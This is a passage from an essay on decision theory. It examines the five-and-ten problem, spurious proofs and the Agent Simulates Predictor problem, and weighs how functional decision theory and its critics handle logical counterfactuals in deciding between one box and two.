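Let A() be a cautious-looking program. It searches every proof up to some length for a proof of a sentence of the form "A() = 5 implies U() = x, and A() = 10 implies U() = y", where x is larger than y. If it finds one, it has proved that taking the $5 bill pays more, so it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

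If the length limit is large enough, it takes the $5. Let S be the sentence "A() = 5 implies U() = 5, and A() = 10 implies U() = 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof within the limit. The agent then finds a proof of the kind it is looking for and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the $5 bill is worth $5. The second half is true as well, because it starts from a false supposition.
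3. So if S has a short enough proof, S is true. This follows from the code alone, so the agent's own system can prove it. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, S does have a short enough proof.
4. The agent finds a proof of this kind and takes the $5.

People who study these agents call such a proof *spurious*, although nothing in it is false and the agent's axioms may be sound. "Implies" here is the material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the agent makes its reason for refusing the $10 true by refusing it.

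The safeguards from earlier models prevent this problem. The agent with a halting oracle takes any action that PA proves it won't take, so a spurious proof against taking the $10 would make it take the $10. Exploration prevents the problem for agents that use probabilities, so Demski thought it barely worth mentioning in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*.

### Why the safeguards don't help in ASP

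The losing agent in ASP also acts on a proof that the better option leads to $0, but it finds this proof by calculating the prediction and then reading both payoffs from the code of U(). The proof isn't spurious, because the agent never has to suppose that it won't one-box and would find the same payoffs if it didn't know what it was going to do.

An agent can therefore handle the five-and-ten problem perfectly and still lose in ASP, because the safeguards have no error to correct. The rule of taking any action that PA rules out never applies, since PA doesn't prove in advance that the agent won't one-box. Unpredictable trials don't help either, because the box really is empty when the agent one-boxes at random.

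The two problems also differ in what an outsider would have to change to get the right answer. In the five-and-ten problem, she can replace A() with a program that takes the $10 and read the payoff from U(). In ASP, U() calls the agent's program to find out what the agent does, and Omega() examines the program's text. An outsider who put a simple one-boxing program in both places would find a full box. The losing agent in effect changes only the program that U() calls, not the text that Omega() examines. If that is a mistake, it concerns what the agent should hold fixed when it supposes that it one-boxes, and a better reading of "implies" won't correct it.

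### What FDT does with a prediction it already knows

An FDT agent uses the graph G to determine what to hold fixed. The agent's beliefs, P, include variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a variable for 6288 + 1048, which should have most of its probability on 7336. In ASP, one of these variables stands for the output of Omega(). After running the predictor, the agent is certain of that variable's value.

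Drescher's argument relied on this certainty surviving when the agent considers each action. It does survive under ordinary conditional probability. But the *do* operator works differently, because it recomputes everything downstream of the agent's function, however sure the agent was of the old values. So the answer depends on whether the graph has an arrow from the agent's function to the prediction:

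| Graph | What the agent has calculated | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow to the prediction | Either prediction | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| No arrow | Box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| No arrow | Box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

With the arrow, an FDT agent one-boxes regardless of what it has calculated. A predictor who can foresee this fills the box, and the agent gets $1 million. Without the arrow, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

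Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that some supporters hope to replace the *do* operator with a way of conditioning on logical facts. If that worked like ordinary conditioning, the resulting version of FDT would two-box in ASP for Drescher's reason. So two versions of FDT could give opposite advice.

It isn't obvious which graph is right. By definition, two systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it, and Omega() never runs A(). However, Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to work from properties of a representation of the agent, and they say that two calculators with different designs can give equivalent answers. A predictor that proves a theorem about the agent's source code seems to fit that description.

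They also draw arrows freely elsewhere. In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift in return for $1,000, payable on arrival in town. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. An FDT agent pays, because if its function returned "don't pay", the driver would very probably have left it behind. If she is equally accurate with honest and dishonest agents, a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing costs $990,000. The driver presumably reads faces and voices rather than running a copy of the agent. If she gets an arrow, it is hard to see why a predictor who has proved what the agent will do should not get one too.

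### Seeing the prediction and calculating it

When both boxes are transparent, an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even when it can see the million in the other box. An agent that has simulated the predictor knows what is in the opaque box as surely as if it could see inside. If seeing the money shouldn't change the agent's choice, it is natural to think calculating the prediction shouldn't either.

FDT's formula treats what the agent sees differently from what it calculates, though. An observation enters the formula as an input, x. When the agent sees a full box, it intervenes on the variable for what FDT returns when the box is full, and its beliefs P stay the same. So when it imagines taking both boxes, it imagines that it would probably have seen an empty box. The result of a calculation changes P directly instead of entering as an input. An FDT agent can therefore one-box with transparent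 boxes and two-box in ASP without breaking its own rule.

One could count the calculated prediction as an input. ASP would then be nearly the same as the problem with transparent boxes, except that the predictor with transparent boxes considers what the agent would do on seeing a full box, while the predictor in ASP considers only what the agent will do. This difference does not always matter. Suppose the predictor in ASP looks only for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and leaves the box empty if she finds none. The agent simulates her and copies her prediction.

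1. If she finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, she predicts one-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.
2. She can prove step 1 from the two programs. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, she can therefore prove that the agent one-boxes, provided that her search goes far enough.
3. She fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000 despite having simulated her completely.

If the predictor looked only for a proof of two-boxing and filled the box otherwise, the agent would get $1,000 by the same argument. Copying is therefore safe only if the agent knows how the predictor searches, while always one-boxing is safe against either predictor.

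The formula may not require FDT to treat seeing and calculating alike, but the arguments for FDT strongly support doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box partly by pointing out that CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to do so if they had advance notice. An agent with advance notice of ASP would likewise bind itself to one-box. They also claim that FDT agents never expect to be worse off for learning something, which is false if FDT two-boxes in ASP. Before the predictor makes her prediction, such an agent would pay up to $999,000 to lose its ability to simulate her, because she would then expect it to one-box.

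FDT already requires the agent to suppose that its own function returns something it doesn't. A defender of FDT therefore can't support the distinction by arguing that the agent could have seen either a full box or an empty one, whereas Omega() has only one possible output, so that planning for the other output means planning for a contradiction. Anyone who accepts FDT because of transparent boxes has good reason to one-box in ASP, while someone who thinks, as Schwarz does, that leaving the visible $1,000 behind is absurd can consistently take both boxes in each problem.

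### ASP as a test that logical counterfactuals must pass

Some people conclude that ASP shows what correct logical counterfactuals would have to be like. Their argument runs as follows.

1. The predictor reached her prediction by reasoning correctly about the agent's program.
2. If that program had returned something else, correct reasoning about it would have led to a different prediction.
3. When the agent supposes that its program returns something else, it should change everything that depends on what the program returns.
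4. So when it considers one-boxing, it should imagine a full box, even if it has calculated that the box is empty.

On this view the agent should one-box, and it gets $1,000,000 if the predictor can follow the argument. If the view is right, the theorems about proof-based agents show only that agents should not base their decisions on provable conditionals.

Step 2 is the weakest. Suppose the millionth string the predictor checked was a proof that A() returns 2. If A() instead returns 1, that string might no longer be a proof, which would change the facts about which symbols follow from which others. Or it might still be a proof, in which case her axioms prove something false. The second possibility seems to change less mathematics, and in that case she still predicts two-boxing and the box is still empty. If the agent should imagine the smallest change that makes it one-box, it makes the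 same comparison as the agent that loses.

The best answer is that this measures the change in the wrong way. An agent in ASP may believe both that the prediction matches its choice and that the prediction is two-boxing. When it supposes that it one-boxes, it has to give up one of these beliefs. People usually keep the more general one. If a thermometer shows 15 degrees and somebody asks what it would show in a hotter room, it is sensible to keep the assumption that the thermometer tracks the room's temperature and give up the reading of 15. In the same way, the agent should keep the belief that the predictor's output matches the choices of the programs she analyses, and give up the belief that her output in this case is two-boxing.

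This is persuasive if the agent can say how far the change extends, which is difficult. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks whether we may hold FDT's outputs in other problems fixed when we suppose that its output in one problem is different. In ASP the predictor probably relies on a general fact, such as that this agent takes an extra $1,000 whenever it knows what is in the boxes. If the supposition changes only the agent's choice today, that choice is an exception to the general fact. The predictor may not have noticed the exception and may still predict two-boxing. If the supposition changes the general fact, the agent has to imagine leaving free money behind in other situations too, and perhaps count those losses against one-boxing.

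### The case for taking both boxes

Others think that two-boxing is the right choice and that getting only $1,000 doesn't count against it. One argument is that the losing agent in LaVictoire's Case 2 should take the $1,000 it can be sure of, because it can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent and so can't prove that the predictor hasn't made a mistake.

This excuse works for that agent but not for some others. In the version with second-level oracles, the agent can prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, yet it still two-boxes. An agent that uses probabilities can come to trust the predictor almost completely. Drescher's description also stipulates that the predictor understands the agent, so an agent that doubts this is doubting part of the problem. Doubt alone is also a poor reason to give up a chance at $1,000,000 for $1,000.

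A second argument accepts that the predictor is right, and denies that her prediction depends on the agent's function:

1. FDT recommends one-boxing only if the prediction depends on the agent's function.
2. A predictor who puts people into categories, and goes by what is typical of each, doesn't make predictions that depend on it. (An FDT agent takes both boxes against the predictor who goes by birthplace.)
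3. The predictor in ASP puts the agent into the category of UDT agents with plenty of computing power, and knows that these agents two-box.
4. So an FDT agent should take both boxes.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) defends two-boxing against predictors of this general kind. He describes predictors who could exist today, who would examine a person, perhaps look up her age, school grades and place of birth, and use statistical patterns in who takes one box and who takes two. Such a predictor could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Neal argues that taking both boxes is still rational, because the person deliberates after the boxes are filled and nothing she thinks can change their contents.

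Neal instead recommends one-boxing when the predictor is almost perfect. He argues that such accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that on one common view of consciousness the simulation would be conscious too. The participant then can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Even CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, because it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box if she is the simulation and costs her $1,000 if she is the original.

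Neal's reasons favour two-boxing in ASP, because the predictor doesn't simulate the agent and so the agent can't be a simulation. But he considers only predictors that use statistical patterns or simulate the participant's thoughts, and not one that proves theorems about a program. That omission is reasonable, because his participants are human. ASP also falls outside his definition of a Newcomb problem, which requires that, given the participant's choice, nothing she knows changes the probability that the prediction is correct. ASP fails this requirement because an agent that has calculated that the predictor predicts two-boxing knows the prediction is correct if it two-boxes and wrong if it one-boxes.

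The argument about categories is weakest at its second premise, which holds for only some categories. A Scot would have been born in Scotland whatever her decision function returned, but a program belongs to the category "programs that provably two-box here" only because of what it returns. Even a predictor who never studied the agent, and only looked up what FDT agents had done in exactly this situation, would be using a record that depends on FDT. As Schwarz points out, if FDT recommended two-boxing, every FDT agent in history would two-box. The prediction would be independent of the agent's function only if the predictor went by a bare label. Suppose somebody wrote a rule to leave the box empty for anything called "UDT" without working out what UDT recommends. Two-boxing is correct against that rule, and one-boxing gets nothing.

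In a 2019 critique of FDT, the philosopher William MacAskill objected to having to draw such a line at all. If a predictor who responds to a crude sign gradually becomes one who models the agent, FDT's advice must at some point switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. It seems odd that a tiny change in how the predictor thinks should matter so much.

An agent that is unsure which graph is correct can average over both. Let t be its probability that the prediction depends on its function. If it has calculated that the box is empty, one-boxing is worth t × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. If it has calculated that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth t × $1,000 + (1 − t) × $1,001,000. In both cases, one-boxing is better if t is above 0.1%. So the agent can choose without settling the definition of subjunctive dependence. It should take both boxes only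 if it is at least 99.9% sure that there is no dependence, and the argument about categories doesn't justify nearly that much confidence.

### Is the requirement empty?

The most radical reply is that there is no fact about what would happen if a function returned a different output from the one it actually returns. If so, requiring "correct" counterfactuals to make the prediction vary with the agent's choice is just requiring the agent to one-box.

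Demski came to a similar view while working on ASP. He writes in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that the word "counterfactual" gives people "enough freedom to claim just about anything". They can pack whatever they want the agent to think into its counterfactuals and hope that somebody will formalize them later. He thinks this is tempting because we look at the decision problem from outside and can see how different agents do in it, while the agent is inside the problem, where there is only one agent and things are as they are.

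Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion from the way mathematicians use impossible suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, but everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. An FDT agent that reasoned this way would conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

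MacAskill also argues that it can be unclear whether two systems compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows negative results without a minus sign and positive results with one. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours seems to depend on how its users interpret the sign, and he doubts that there is any further fact. The question is harder in ASP, because the predictor's program looks nothing like the agent's.

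An obvious remedy, using ordinary expectations, would make FDT into a kind of EDT. The agent would ask how much money it would expect to have on learning that its algorithm one-boxes. Suppose the predictor bases its prediction on a gene that is common among one-boxers. Learning that one's algorithm one-boxes is evidence of having the gene, so the remedy recommends one-boxing, although FDT is supposed to take both boxes here. Counting only evidence about other algorithms does not help, because somebody could build a machine that runs a program to detect the gene and fills the box accordingly. The agent's choice would then be evidence about that program's output.

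If the objection is right, FDT gives no advice in ASP and the agent has to use another theory, but the critics disagree about which one. Schwarz favours CDT, which takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Demski prefers to condition as EDT does, but using the agent's beliefs from an earlier stage, before it has worked out the prediction. The agent then takes one box and gets $1 million. He thinks each stage of calculation gives a different picture of how the payoff depends on the choice, and that none is the correct one, although some have more of the properties people want from a counterfactual.

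FDT's defenders can answer that every deterministic agent compares actions it won't take, so every decision theory requires agents to imagine impossibilities. Schwarz rejects this. He says that when a CDT agent that will two-box considers one-boxing, it imagines its decision function returning one-boxing, not the function returning one thing while the agent does another. This seems right about most versions of CDT, but only if "its decision function" can refer to a different function in the imagined scenario. If it refers to the same mathematical object with the same inputs, the scenario is as impossible as those FDT requires.

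The five-and-ten problem gives defenders a stronger answer. Everybody agrees that an account is bad if it implies the $10 bill would have been worth nothing, so some choices of counterfactuals are better than others. A requirement can likewise rule out bad proposals without picking out a single good one. Requiring the prediction to vary with the choice in ASP is far from empty, because it rules out both provable conditionals and ordinary conditioning on everything the agent has calculated. But the objection is right that this requirement takes for granted that one-boxing is correct in ASP, so it can't also be evidence for one-boxing. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the comparison with transparent boxes.

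### Supposing that one uses a different algorithm

Schwarz suggested that FDT could avoid impossible suppositions by having the agent suppose that it is the kind of agent who one-boxes in this problem. Such agents could exist, so the supposition is not impossible. Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, although he favours CDT.

Kocurek distinguishes two ways of understanding the phrase "my decision algorithm". It can refer to the particular function the agent actually uses, which couldn't have returned anything else, or to whatever algorithm the agent uses, as "the president" can refer to whoever holds the office. In the second sense, "if my decision algorithm returned one-boxing" describes an ordinary possibility in which the agent uses a different algorithm. Kocurek argues that this is enough for FDT to one-box in Newcomb's problem.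 This second reading also suits human beings, who rarely know what algorithm they use.

In ASP, this reading favours one-boxing. If the agent used an algorithm that one-boxes, the predictor would have examined that algorithm and, if she could follow it, filled the box. The agent must imagine an algorithm she can predict, since some one-boxing programs are too complicated for her. It must also suppose that she examined the imagined algorithm. If it holds fixed that she examined its actual source code, switching to another algorithm does not change what is in the box. Kocurek describes the output of the agent's algorithm as a common cause of the choice and the prediction, and on that description the agent should let the prediction change.

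However, Yudkowsky and Soares considered a related variant of FDT and thought it gained nothing. In their variant, the agent asks what would happen if it made its decisions with some other function, f, while the predictor predicts the agent's actual function, d. To get the right answer, the agent must imagine that everybody who predicts d does so as if d behaved like f, which is the same impossible supposition as before. This problem seems less serious if the predictor examines whichever agent turns up, because she would then have examined f. But the formal agents in ASP know their own source code and know that the predictor's program contains it. Kocurek accepts that an agent may be certain which algorithm it uses, and certain that it would use that algorithm whatever the algorithm returned. The two readings are then equivalent, and the agent must reason about impossibilities. He thinks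 this is more likely to be true of artificial agents than of people.

For such agents, he points to existing philosophical accounts of reasoning about the impossible. Some rank impossible worlds by how similar they are to ours, and others add mathematical facts to causal graphs. He prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. This answers another of Schwarz's worries, that beliefs revised under an impossible supposition would break the laws of probability. An agent might become certain of "A and not A" under some deviant meaning of "not", but a theorist who describes the agent's beliefs using the ordinary meaning can still give them probabilities that obey the usual laws.

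It is less clear that this helps in ASP. Suppose the agent reinterprets "A()" as the name of a program that returns 1. It could also reinterpret the text inside Omega() as that program's text, in which case the box is full, or leave that text alone, in which case the box is empty. Kocurek says that context limits which interpretations are reasonable, but he admits that this leaves part of the problem unsolved, and the outcome in ASP depends on that part.

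He also suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which rankings or graphs bring them the most utility. In ASP, the result would depend on how they learn. As Garrabrant's example shows, an agent that tries one-boxing at random will find the box empty and learn a graph without the arrow. To learn a graph with the arrow, it would need trials that the predictor can foresee.

### Looking for correspondences the agent can use

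A more practical response does without logical counterfactuals. It starts from CDT and departs from it only when the agent finds something in the world that works like its own decision process:

1. Work out the best action according to CDT and its expected payoff. This is the baseline.
2. Look for processes in the world that match the agent's own, up to a relabelling of inputs and outputs.
3. For each match, find the pattern of behaviour that pays best if the matching process follows the same pattern. Weight the result by the probability that the match is real.
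4. Adopt the best pattern if it beats the baseline. Otherwise do what CDT recommends.

MacAskill's foreign calculator is not a problem here, because adding or removing a minus sign is a relabelling. The match can also be partial. Two thermostats from different manufacturers match closely enough if both turn on the heating when the room is cold. The agent finds matches by ordinary means, such as comparing code, testing both processes on many inputs and checking a predictor's record.

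This approach also accepts sudden switches in advice of the kind MacAskill complained about. The agent takes both boxes against a predictor who bases the prediction on its nationality, because its behaviour can't change its nationality. It one-boxes against a predictor who simulates it. If it can tell whether it is inside the simulation, it one-boxes there and takes both boxes outside. The advice therefore changes twice, first as the predictor becomes more sophisticated and then as the agent does, each time because the useful match has changed.

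The agent in ASP can look for a match by running Omega() on other programs, including a simple one-boxer and a simple two-boxer. It would see that the prediction matches each program's behaviour, which is good evidence of a match, at least for programs the predictor can analyse. The agent would then one-box, and if the predictor can foresee all of this, the agent gets $1,000,000.

But the result depends on when the agent works out its baseline. Suppose it does so after simulating the predictor and is 90% sure of the match. If it has found the box empty, the baseline is $1,000, and one-boxing scores 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, so it one-boxes and gets nothing. If it has found the box full, the baseline is $1,001,000, which is more than one-boxing can score, so it takes both boxes. An agent that followed the four steps literally would therefore do the opposite of whatever the predictor predicted,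 and no sound predictor could prove what it will do. If the predictor leaves the box empty when she has no proof, the agent gets $0, less than the $1,000 that CDT gets.

The agent avoids this if it calculates the baseline before it simulates the predictor. It then expects an accurate predictor to leave the box empty for an agent that follows CDT, so the baseline is $1,000 and one-boxing does much better. It must also keep using that comparison after it learns the prediction. So even without logical counterfactuals, the agent has to decide which of its own calculations to ignore when it chooses.
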